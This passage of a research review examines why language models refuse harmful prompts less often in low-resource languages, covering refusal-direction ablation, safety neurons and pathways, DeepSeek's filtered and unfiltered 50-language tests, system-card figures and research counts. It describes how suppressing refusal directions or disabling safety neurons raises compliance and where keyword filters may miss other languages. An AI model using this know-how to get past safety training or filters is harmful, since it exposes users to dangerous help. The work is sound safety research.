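| Direction suppressed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

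Transfer is clearly lopsided. The English direction affects Bashkir and Tajik, but the Bashkir direction does almost nothing in English. Because the model already complied with most Bashkir and Tajik prompts, the raw rates leave little room for an increase. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the increase by the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

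The English direction scores 0.81 on Bashkir prompts, and the Tajik direction scores 0 on Tajik ones. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't work reliably in any language.

This is too strong for Tajik. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a corrected effect of 0.63. That is larger than the 0.56 effect of the Belarusian direction on Tajik prompts, and the Belarusian direction counts as a success. Suppressing the Bashkir direction unexpectedly made the model refuse more Bashkir prompts. The increase is too large to be chance, so the direction does affect refusals, though apparently not in the way a refusal direction should.

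The lopsidedness is likely because the model almost never refuses in Bashkir, so researchers have very few refusals from which to learn the Bashkir direction. The English direction comes from clear cases and can act on Bashkir prompts even if the Bashkir direction doesn't act on English ones. When Ivanova strengthened the English direction, compliance fell to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so the model can evidently refuse in these languages much more often than it normally does.

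The separation scores were 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.09 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. They support the explanation Wang's team gave better than that team's own scores did. But the directions were no longer parallel. At the layer under study, only the Belarusian direction lined up with the English one, and the cosine between Bashkir and English was about −0.01. Bashkir came closest to English some five to ten layers later, and Tajik five to ten layers earlier, so a comparison at one fixed layer can miss a similarity elsewhere in the model.

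Translation errors could also weaken a direction. Ivanova used Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, but does not have native proficiency in any of them. Ivanova considers the check weakest for Bashkir.

### The LoDNA measurements

Oppong and colleagues, whose LoDNA prompts come in literal and localized versions, reported the least transfer. They measured how much of the English direction $r_{\text{en}}$ reappears in the direction $r_\ell$ for another language:

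$$\text{retained component}=\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}\times100\%$$

In the invented example, this is 9.6 divided by 25, or 38%, although the cosine is 0.96. The measure equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the arrows' lengths, so it reflects both direction and length. The table gives the results for the literal prompts at layer 16, about halfway through each model.

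| Retained component (%) | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

The retained component is below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairs, and slightly negative in several. The exception is Swahili in Llama, the pair for which a native speaker had noted some concern for safety in the model's replies. The values are low mainly because the arrows pointed in different directions from the English ones, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.14 in those 11 pairs. The cosines and retained components together imply that the arrows were also shorter, between 28% and 60% as long as the English ones, but that difference is too small to explain such low values.

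The localized prompts gave similar results. Within each language, the cosine similarity between the literal and localized directions ranged from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues cite this similarity as part of their evidence that models fail to connect understanding to refusal.

The inference is weak because part of the similarity comes from how the directions are calculated. Both start from the same average of harmless prompts, so anything that distinguishes those prompts from LoDNA's harmful ones appears in both directions. The two versions of a prompt also often differ by only a word or two, so a model that understood little of the Twi could still represent them almost alike.

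### Whether these findings conflict

| | Models | Languages besides English | Prompts | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi models | 13, including Chinese and Yoruba | Harmful and harmless prompts translated from English | Yes |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, with some results for Yoruba | The same set, newly translated | Yes |
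| Oppong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Translated harmful prompts, harmless prompts from other sources | No |

Two models appear in both studies, but Wang's team found nearly parallel directions and Oppong and colleagues found nearly perpendicular ones. These results may not conflict, because the teams tested no language in common and their directions don't measure quite the same thing.

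The two studies differ most in their harmless prompts. Wang's team translated one set into every language, so its differences from the harmful set, other than harm, were roughly the same in each. The LoDNA team took its harmless English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, its Twi ones from a collection of translated English and Twi sentences, and the others from datasets of ordinary instructions. Suppose that harm shifts activations by (4, 3) in both English and Twi, but the Twi set's different topics and style add a further (−7, 1). The Twi direction becomes (−3, 4), which is perpendicular to the English one, so the retained component is zero even though the model represents harm identically in the two languages. The component can fall to zero in this way only if the shift from topics and style is at least as large as the shift from harm. Datasets this different could produce a shift that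 large, but nobody has measured it.

The LoDNA measurements also include all the harmful prompts, whether or not the model was inclined to refuse them. This is right for studying what usually happens to a harmful prompt in Hausa, but it will make the direction look less like the English one than a selection of likely refusals would. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no interventions, so they don't know whether suppressing or strengthening the English direction would change refusals in Hausa. They also trained a classifier to recognize harmful English prompts from Mistral's activations, and it often flagged the harmful Swahili prompts even though the cosine for that pair was negative.

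Even so, differences in method don't fully explain the conflict. Ivanova used translated prompts of both kinds and still found nearly perpendicular refusal directions for Bashkir and Tajik at the standard layer. Directions are probably shared among languages in which a model refuses fairly reliably, including Chinese, German and to a large extent Belarusian. In languages the model has barely learned, intervening inside the model can often still trigger English refusal, but harmful prompts alone don't.

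### Detecting harm and producing a refusal

Models usually refuse harmful prompts, so a refusal direction calculated from harmful and harmless prompts mixes harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the two can be separated. At the end of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

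In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for this split in Sarvam-30B, an open model from the Indian company Sarvam AI that writes out its reasoning before answering. They used 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which they call the harm axis, and separately the difference between refusals and compliant replies.

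The harm axis was nearly the same across languages. At layer 11 of 19, the cosine similarity between the English axis and each Indian language's axis was about 0.90. The middle layers also held the least information about which language the prompt was in. A simple classifier identified the language 99.6% of the time at the first layer but only 40% at layer 11, compared with 17% for random guessing.

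The difference between refusing and complying was almost perpendicular to the harm axis, and it was largest in the last layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small networks ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, the overlap was zero to two experts, about what would be expected by chance. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in every language, and that the safety gap arises later, when it has to turn detection into a refusal.

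Their causal test complicates the claim that the gap is "not a failure to detect harm". They took prompts in Indian languages that the model had complied with and strengthened the harm signal throughout its reply. The model then refused 65% of the harmful prompts and only 4% of the harmless ones, while a random change of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Detection therefore influences refusal, but if a stronger signal restores so many refusals, the original signal may have been too weak. The harm axis was 37.4 units long in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, like the short arrow in the invented example. The claim is safe only if it means that the model still detects harm to some degree.

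The perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. The last layers prepare the next word, so a model about to write a refusal will differ there from one about to comply, whatever the cause. The researchers tried to cause refusals by strengthening this late difference, and succeeded in at most one case out of five.

Some of these results carried over to a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of the harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% of those in English. The experts it used also overlapped across languages in the middle layers and separated by the final layers. This version did not reason before answering, so it couldn't be used to test the claim that Sarvam-30B's refusals build up over the reply.

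By the LoDNA measure, Sarvam-30B would retain about 53% to 60% of the English signal in Indian languages, far more than small general models retain in Twi and Hausa. Sarvam-30B was designed for Indian languages and tested with matched harmless prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the model, the languages and the prompts.

### Shared neurons and pathways

Other researchers have looked for the individual parts of a model that produce refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied neurons, which are single units within a layer. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who ran MultiJail on 61 configurations.) For English and each of six other languages, including Chinese, Thai and Bengali, they identified neurons in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They used the term "shared safety neurons"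 for those that a language had in common with English. These made up less than 0.3% of the total.

Disabling all of a language's safety neurons raised Qwen's average unsafe rate on translated AdvBench prompts from 15.6% to 41.5%, while disabling the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Disabling only the shared safety neurons raised the average outside English from 18.1% to 27.6%. Zhang and colleagues call these two effects comparable and argue that the other languages depend strictly on English safety neurons. The dependence seems only partial, because disabling the shared neurons raised Qwen's unsafe rate by 9.5 points, compared with 26 for the full set. In Llama, the increases were 6 and 37 points.

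Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argued that single neurons are too small a unit. They looked for pathways, pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together on harmful prompts, or where a change in one changes the other. They compared English with nine languages, and tested the pathways by replacing the neurons' activity with its average on harmless prompts. These are the unsafe rates outside English on AdvBench:

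| Unsafe rate (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 31.4 | 32.5 |
| Random pathways disrupted | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| All safety pathways disrupted | 60.3 | 82.7 |
| Only those shared with English disrupted | 52.7 | 91.7 |

Here the shared part has most of the effect, so the two teams disagree about how much of the safety in other languages depends on English. This may be because one team examined attention and the other examined the feed-forward part of each layer. Strangely, disrupting the shared pathways weakened Qwen's safety more than disrupting all the pathways did. Perhaps the larger disruption also damaged the model's writing, leaving fewer usable harmful replies.

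Both teams also found that models are safer in languages that share more with English. This could be because English safety training reaches other languages through shared parts of the model, or because languages with more training data both share more with English and are safer. Stronger evidence for the first explanation comes from Miao and colleagues, who updated only the English safety pathways of Gemma 2 9B and lowered its unsafe rates even in languages they had left out of the training data.

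In their tests of the unmodified models, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.5% of the AdvBench prompts in English and 12.5% in Chinese, very close to the compliance rates that Wang and colleagues found. For Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 1.0% and 1.2%. The Llama model's weakness in Chinese therefore seems to be real, and avoidable in a model of similar size.

### Features that mix safety with language

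In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied the three models that Wang's team had examined most closely, and were more sceptical of universality. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few simpler directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Using harmful prompts in eight languages, they picked the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful reply, the five that best predicted a safe one, and the five that best identified the language.

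In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but the features predicted the reply best in later layers. English shared the fewest in the late layers of all three models. This is surprising if refusal in other languages draws on English, but it doesn't refute the transfer that Wang's team found. All of the prompts were potentially harmful questions, so the features distinguish questions the model answered badly from ones it handled safely. They differ from a direction between harmful and harmless prompts, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar acknowledge that five features are only a small part of it.

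They also tested whether changing safety features affects the language of the reply. When they replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, Llama kept writing in Vietnamese, but the share of Vietnamese lines in Qwen's replies fell by 61 percentage points. Qwen's safety features for the two languages were much more alike than Llama's, and they overlapped with the features that identify the language. Something similar might explain why Krasnodębska and colleagues' smaller model often switched languages after safety training, though no one has checked.

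### Closed models

All of these methods need a model's weights, or at least its activations, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release for their flagship models. Only their own staff can make these measurements. Outsiders can't safely infer the results from open models, because even open models of about the same size differ widely. The Swahili signal is 27% of the English signal in Llama and −7% in Mistral. Most of the models in these studies are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

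An outside tester who finds that a closed model complies with harmful requests more often in Hindi can't tell whether the model is poor at detecting harm in Hindi or detects it well and still fails to refuse. The first problem might require training the model to recognize harmful requests in Hindi, and the second might require more training in refusing them. The tester also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model's safety training or from a separate filter that the company has placed around the model. Such a filter doesn't show up in measurements of a refusal direction.

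## What developers and governments report about deployed systems

Unlike an outside tester, a company that runs its own model can switch the filter off and repeat the test. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this in 50 languages and published both sets of results. Anthropic tests its models in seven languages but has published a single rate for all seven languages. Governments have also run some tests and promised more.

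### DeepSeek's test in 50 languages

The results are in the safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduces R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, which it grouped under discrimination, crime, harm to people, and ethics. It translated these 560 questions into English, and later into 50 languages, using a language model whose translations people corrected. Common languages got the full set and rarer ones a sample, for a total of 9,330 questions, or about 187 per language. With that total, at most 16 of the 50 languages can have had the full set.

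GPT-4o labelled each reply. A safe reply addressed the question and warned about the risk, a rejection simply declined, and everything else was unsafe. Safe replies earned 5 points, rejections 4 and unsafe replies 0. If $u$ is the share of unsafe replies and $r$ the share of rejections, the score as a fraction of the maximum is

$$\text{score}=1-u-0.2\,r$$

DeepSeek published the scores for the 50 languages. It published the unsafe and rejection rates for the original Chinese and English questions, and the first column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to those rates. V3 is the company's general-purpose model.

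| Score (%) | Chinese and English | 50 languages |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| R1 with filter | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| V3 without filter | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| V3 with filter | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 75.2 |

Going from two languages to 50 made almost no difference to R1, Claude or GPT-4o, while V3 without its filter did five or six points worse. This effect is much smaller than the 2023 tests would suggest, perhaps partly because the questions are different. On MultiJail, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 1% of the English prompts. In this test, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 22% of the Chinese and English questions, and Claude to 10.7%. When a model fails this often in its best languages, most of the failures probably come from how it handles delicate questions in general, or from a strict judge, and a weakness in one language adds little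 to the total.

The average could also hide low scores in a few languages. DeepSeek calls a language high-risk for a model if the score is below 60. R1 had no high-risk languages even without its filter, and neither did Claude. V3 without its filter had one, and GPT-4o had two. DeepSeek concludes that R1 has "no obvious language-specific vulnerabilities". That is too generous, because a language with a score of 61 could have an unsafe rate of up to 39% and still not count as high-risk. The scores for rarer languages are also imprecise, because with a sample of 100 questions, chance alone could move a score like R1's by about eight points in either direction.

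DeepSeek ran this test on its own product, with its own questions and its own definition of safe. It had also trained R1 with a reward model built from 106,000 prompts, with replies labelled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines, so the training may have favoured the kind of replies the test counts as safe. If so, it didn't help much, since R1 without its filter has the lowest score in both columns. The use of GPT-4o as judge is a bigger concern, because GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. DeepSeek reports that sampled labels matched human ones more than 95% of the time, but that figure comes from the Chinese and English questions.

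### What the filter adds

DeepSeek's filter, which it calls a risk control system, is a system-level safeguard, so it works whether or not the model has learned to refuse. After each turn of a conversation, the service compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If the question matches, the service sends it and the reply to V3, along with 11 safety standards. V3 identifies any standards the reply violates, and the service uses that result to decide whether to withdraw the reply.

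On the Chinese and English questions, the filter reduced R1's unsafe replies from 25.2% to 8.5%, but it also reduced safe replies from 69.2% to 64.2% and raised rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. If the filter only withdrew replies and never changed them, it caught about two-thirds of the unsafe ones and withdrew about one in 14 of the safe ones. Most of this loss of safe replies doesn't show in the scores, because a safe reply that is withdrawn loses only one point out of five.

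The keyword list may be a weak point in other languages, since a question that matches nothing on the list never reaches V3. On average, the filter seems to have worked about as well outside Chinese and English, adding 11.7 points to R1's score across the 50 languages, compared with 12.4 in Chinese and English. But the list could still miss most harmful questions in a few languages without changing the average much.

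The filter protects only people who use DeepSeek's own service. R1's weights are public, so anyone can run the model or build a product on it without the filter. The filter matters most for jailbreaks: when DeepSeek added jailbreak texts to its questions, R1's unsafe rate rose to 85.9% without the filter and fell to 4.3% with it, mainly because the service rejected 87.3% of the requests. A Swahili speaker who uses R1 through another company's app may therefore have much less protection than someone who uses DeepSeek's service. An outside test of the downloaded model would also be weak evidence of how safe the official service is.

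The same problem affects DeepSeek's comparison with its competitors, because its figures for Claude and GPT-4o reflect any filters those companies run. R1 with its filter is therefore the fairer match for Claude, and it scored 2.4 points lower than Claude across the 50 languages. R1 without its filter scored within a point of GPT-4o, which may have had a filter.

### One rate for seven languages

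In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on how it tested the model. The report covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The harmful prompts span 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and the company counts a reply as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm requested.

The model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of these prompts when Anthropic tested it without added instructions, which is how outside developers receive it. The rate rose to 99.53% with the instructions used in claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product. The model declined none of the harmless prompts without those instructions and 0.34% with them. So written instructions can prevent most harmful replies while causing few refusals of harmless requests, at least on these prompts. Neither test included the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs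 around the model in production.

Both harmless rates combine all seven languages, but the higher one still limits how large a language gap could be. Suppose each language had the same number of prompts. If every harmful reply on claude.ai had been in Hindi, the Hindi rate would have been

$$7\times 99.53-6\times 100=96.7\%$$

and no language could have done worse. The same calculation for the model without instructions gives 62.7%. A gap that large is unlikely, but the combined rate can't rule it out. Anthropic blames most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against its previous model on questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to decline the explicit request and then give practical details meant to reduce harm. That habit could appear in any language.

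*Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless rate of 97.84% and "minimal differences" across the same seven languages. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic's models no longer have a large gap in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi on the company's own prompts. The seven languages don't include Bengali, Swahili, Zulu or any of the others in which researchers have found the largest gaps.

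Anthropic sometimes tests in seven languages, but it ran its 2025 single-turn safety tests of Claude Opus 4.1 only in English, as part of a shortened evaluation, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The harmless rate of 98.76% therefore doesn't measure safety in other languages and can't be compared with the later multilingual figures.

Yong and colleagues show that a safety score averaged across languages can mislead. They took the 2023 XSafety results and listed each model's score in its worst language alongside its average. ChatGPT had the best average harmlessness score, 85.6 against 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2. But ChatGPT's lowest score was 62.6, in Bengali, while PaLM-2's was 70.1, in Japanese. Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. Someone choosing a model for Bengali speakers by its average would have picked ChatGPT over PaLM-2, even though PaLM-2 scored 78.1 in Bengali.

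Developers also report what they did to make a model safe, which is easier to publish than results. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model. This shows that OpenAI looked for problems in many languages, but not how often the model refused in any of them or how much of the testing was in English.

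The card does compare English with other languages for one safeguard, a classifier that checks whether GPT-4o's speech has strayed from its approved voices. The classifier caught every deviation in both groups, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in the other languages combined. OpenAI still warned that its moderation might cut off some non-English conversations unnecessarily.

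In a May 2025 count, Yong and colleagues found reports of multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five of 24 leading models. The models came from the top of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies, and the survey cites Meta, Cohere and OpenAI as companies that have made such efforts. The count is based on what developers report doing and doesn't measure whether the efforts worked, so a developer can qualify without publishing a refusal rate for any language.

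### Chinese-developed models in Chinese and English

If refusals are weaker in other languages because most safety training is in English, a model trained on mostly Chinese safety data should have weaker refusals in English. DeepSeek's original test is nearly ideal for checking this because it has the same 560 questions in both languages, but the company published only the combined rates.

Independent results discussed earlier differ on whether Chinese developers' models are safer in English than in Chinese. In the refusal-direction tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was safer in English than in Chinese, though the gap was about half the size of the one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 rerun of MultiJail, DeepSeek's model was less safe in English than in any of the other nine languages, including Chinese.

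The DeepSeek result fits the prediction, but xAI's Grok, an American model, had the same pattern, which Chinese safety data is unlikely to explain. The two tests also used different prompts, and one counted refusals while the other judged whether replies were safe.

A developer's nationality also doesn't reliably show which languages its safety data is in. A Chinese company can train on public English datasets, or on replies generated by an American model. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to know how many of a model's safety examples were in each language. Without those counts, the evidence from Chinese-developed models neither confirms nor refutes the explanation based on training data.

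### A test in the EU's official languages

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested five leading models of the time in all 24 official languages of the European Union. They took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake, and used Google Translate to put them into each language. GPT-4o mini sorted the replies into accepted, rejected and unclear. They then estimated how the probability that a model would comply with a harmful prompt depended on the language's share of Common Crawl:

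$$P(\text{complies})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 X)}}$$

Here $X$ is the logarithm of the language's share. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the model complied more often in languages with less text.

| Model | $\beta_1$ | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.37 |
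| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | 0.37 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Only Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o had a relationship too strong to attribute to chance. If the logarithm is natural, a language with a hundredth as much text would double the odds that GPT-4o complied and multiply Mistral's odds by about 2.4. This effect is moderate, since doubling the odds would raise a 5% compliance rate to about 10%.

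Claude and Gemini complied with only one or two harmful prompts in a hundred, too few to distinguish a trend from chance. Their estimated slopes were still two-thirds as steep as GPT-4o's, so the results don't show that they were equally safe in every language. Llama was the only one of the five models whose estimated slope had the opposite sign.

None of the models declined harmless prompts significantly more often in languages with less text. The fitted refusal rates were high in every language, from around 40% for GPT-4o and Mistral to nearly 90% for Gemini. The prompts were chosen to cause mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

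The translations are the weakest part of the test. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 harmful prompts that had been accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation. They acknowledge that such errors could overturn a borderline result. The EU's languages are also a fairly easy set, since almost all its citizens have a first language with substantial text online. By the paper's count, only 2.2 million people in the EU have a low-resource official language as their mother tongue.

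The test cost about 135 dollars in fees for 24,000 replies. Human translation and checking would cost much more, but the expense of running prompts shouldn't stop a large developer from publishing results for each language.

### Joint tests by governments

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint test that Singapore's institute led with public bodies from seven other countries, including Japan, Kenya and France, and from the European Union. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Mandarin Chinese, Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili, and tested models for five kinds of harm.

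The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in 2026 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). According to the paper's summary, safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. LLM judges also disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

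Japanese has a great deal of text online, so the disagreement in Japanese means a developer can't assume that an automatic judge is reliable in every high-resource language. DeepSeek's scores for 50 languages all depend on one judge. The disagreement can't be used to correct those scores, because it doesn't show whether the judges made models look safer or less safe than they were.

In a separate exercise, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had over 350 people from nine Asian countries test models for stereotypes in regional languages, and they elicited more than 1,000. This shows that local testers can find problems that outsiders might miss, but the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. Stereotyping is also a different problem from complying with a harmful request.

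### Commitments and recommendations

According to the Forum, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognized in February 2026 that models need stronger multilingual capabilities and tests in under-represented languages and cultures. This statement concerns future work and provides no evidence that any model has become safer in Hindi or Swahili.

The Forum's brief, published in July, states that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. It gives no figures to support this, but an association of developers has little reason to exaggerate its members' neglect. The brief acknowledges that nobody knows whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters around it, or both. It therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, as DeepSeek did.

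Its main subject is help with weapons and serious cyberattacks. Most tests for such help are in English. The Forum wants these tests to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the sources available in their language. A refusal rate doesn't measure this, because a model might comply in a language but write answers too poor to be useful, or it might supply technical knowledge that a speaker of that language would otherwise struggle to find.

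The Forum suggests full testing for a group of priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. Tests of deliberate misuse should cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language, including one with few ordinary users. Each test needs people who know both the language and the dangerous subject, and few people know both. Export controls can limit who may see the prompts, and each translator who handles them adds to the risk of a leak.

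It also recommends reporting results separately for each language and kind of harm, and checking LLM judges in each language before relying on them. Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, published its combined rate for seven languages less than two months later.

Kanepajs and colleagues want the EU to require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to publish how well each model works in the 24 official EU languages and how easily it can be jailbroken in any language. One of their reasons is that failing to keep models equally safe across languages could violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of language.

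Kanepajs and colleagues would require disclosure first and leave minimum scores for later, because there is no agreed test to base them on. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for these models, would enforce the disclosure requirement, and outside auditors would get more access than ordinary users have. Since companies tend to release the same model worldwide, people outside the EU could benefit too. The researchers acknowledge that developers might treat the reports as a formality without making their models safer.

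## Counts of the research literature by language

Most research on language model safety covers only English, and few researchers in the field test models in Bengali or Somali. Several teams have counted papers or datasets to measure the imbalance.

### How the 2025 survey counted papers

The main count of papers is in the 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues, who also did the count of developers' reports mentioned earlier. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for research on language technology, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They labelled nearly 300 papers by hand, by topic and language. If a paper didn't name its languages, they looked up its datasets. They discarded 28% of the papers as unrelated to language model safety.

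The labels seem reliable, since pairs of annotators who labelled the same 20 papers mostly agreed on whether a paper covered any language besides English, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.81. But "safety" here includes social bias, invented facts, privacy and policy as well as jailbreaks, so many of the papers have little to do with refusal. The gap between English and other languages was widest in research on jailbreaks and on alignment, a category that includes general methods of safety training.

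In the table, "all others" means papers on a single non-English language or on several languages, which may include English. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Year | English only | All others | Difference | Share of all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

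### Whether the gap is growing

Yong's team describes the language gap as growing. The difference between the two counts did grow, from 5 papers to 83, but the gap didn't grow as a proportion of papers, because a larger share looked beyond English in 2024 than in 2020.

The two measures diverge because the whole field grew. If a year has $N$ papers and a share $s$ of them look beyond English, the difference is

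$$D=N(1-s)-Ns=N(1-2s)$$

If the non-English share of papers stays constant below one half, the gap between the number of English and non-English papers grows in proportion to the total. The total rose from 7 papers in 2020 to 153 in 2024. If the non-English share had stayed at one in seven, the gap in 2024 would have been 109 papers. The actual gap was 83.

Yong and colleagues' figures show that English-only papers became about 20 times as common, while papers that weren't English-only became 35 times as common. This contradicts their statement that the increase was disproportionately concentrated in English-only research.

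The share of papers that covered languages other than English probably stayed about the same. The 14% for 2020 is one paper out of seven, and a second such paper would have made it 29%, turning the rise into a fall. Combining years gives a steadier comparison. The share was 19% (6 of 31 papers) from 2020 to 2022 and 23% (43 of 187) in 2023 and 2024.

The absolute gap still matters to someone who needs evidence about a particular language, because 35 papers in a year, spread over dozens of languages, provide little about each one. But the gap would have widened in any fast-growing field that worked mostly in English, so it doesn't show that researchers were turning away from other languages.

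### Chinese, and languages studied in groups

Chinese was the second most studied language, with roughly 20 papers in five years, but English appeared in nearly ten times as many. Chinese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of text can't explain the low count.

Yong and colleagues also found that researchers rarely study languages other than English on their own. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish appeared mostly in papers that covered several languages, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which also covered about 30 other languages. They argue that such broad studies lack the depth to find problems specific to one language. They praise exceptions such as a study of disinformation in Bulgarian and one of offensive language in Nepali.

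This describes how a typical language gets studied better than it describes a typical paper. The survey's percentages for conferences and workshops fit 26 multilingual papers and about 24 on a single language other than English. (That makes 50, one more than the total of the yearly counts.) So about half of the papers that looked beyond English concentrated on one language. Multilingual papers still make up most of the count for each language because a single paper can add 10 or 30 languages to the tally.

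Studying languages together is also useful because measuring a refusal gap requires testing at least two languages on matched prompts. A study confined to Chinese could find dangers that outsiders miss, but it couldn't show whether the model is safer in English.

### Do workshops point to a barrier?

Workshops are usually smaller and less prestigious than the main conferences. They published 17.0% of the English-only papers, 19.2% of the multilingual ones and 25.0% of those on a single non-English language. To explain the difference, Yong and colleagues suggest that non-English work may face a higher barrier to entry at prestigious conferences, or that workshops may be better at fostering new areas of research.

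The difference may not need either explanation, because the numbers are small. Workshops published six of the 24 papers, about two more than they would have at the English-only rate of 17%. If each paper had a 17% chance of appearing in a workshop, six or more of the 24 would do so about 21% of the time.

Even a larger difference wouldn't show that conferences were harder to get into, since authors may choose a workshop because it specializes in their subject or their work is at an early stage. Identifying a barrier would require comparing how often conferences reject papers on different languages, and the survey includes only published papers. Its authors acknowledge this in a footnote, where they also suggest that reviewers may prefer multilingual papers to those on one language. The survey has no data on reviewers' preferences.

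### Papers that never mention English

In 50.6% of the English-only papers, the authors never named the language they studied. In the papers on other languages, they always did. The comparison is a little unfair, since anyone writing about offensive language in Nepali would need to mention Nepali. But leaving out "English" can mislead readers, who may assume that a training method makes a model refuse reliably in any language when the authors tested it only in English.

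Authors who submit papers to ACL conferences already list the languages they studied, but the organizers keep this information private. Yong and colleagues recommend publishing it as a simple remedy. This would also make counts like theirs much easier to repeat.

### What the search missed

The survey did not cover the major machine-learning conferences, so it omitted some of the best-known work on the subject. Only XSafety, of the three studies from October 2023, appeared at a venue the survey covered. MultiJail, the translated test by Deng and colleagues, appeared at one of the excluded conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The test of GPT-4 in Zulu and other languages appeared at a workshop outside the ACL.

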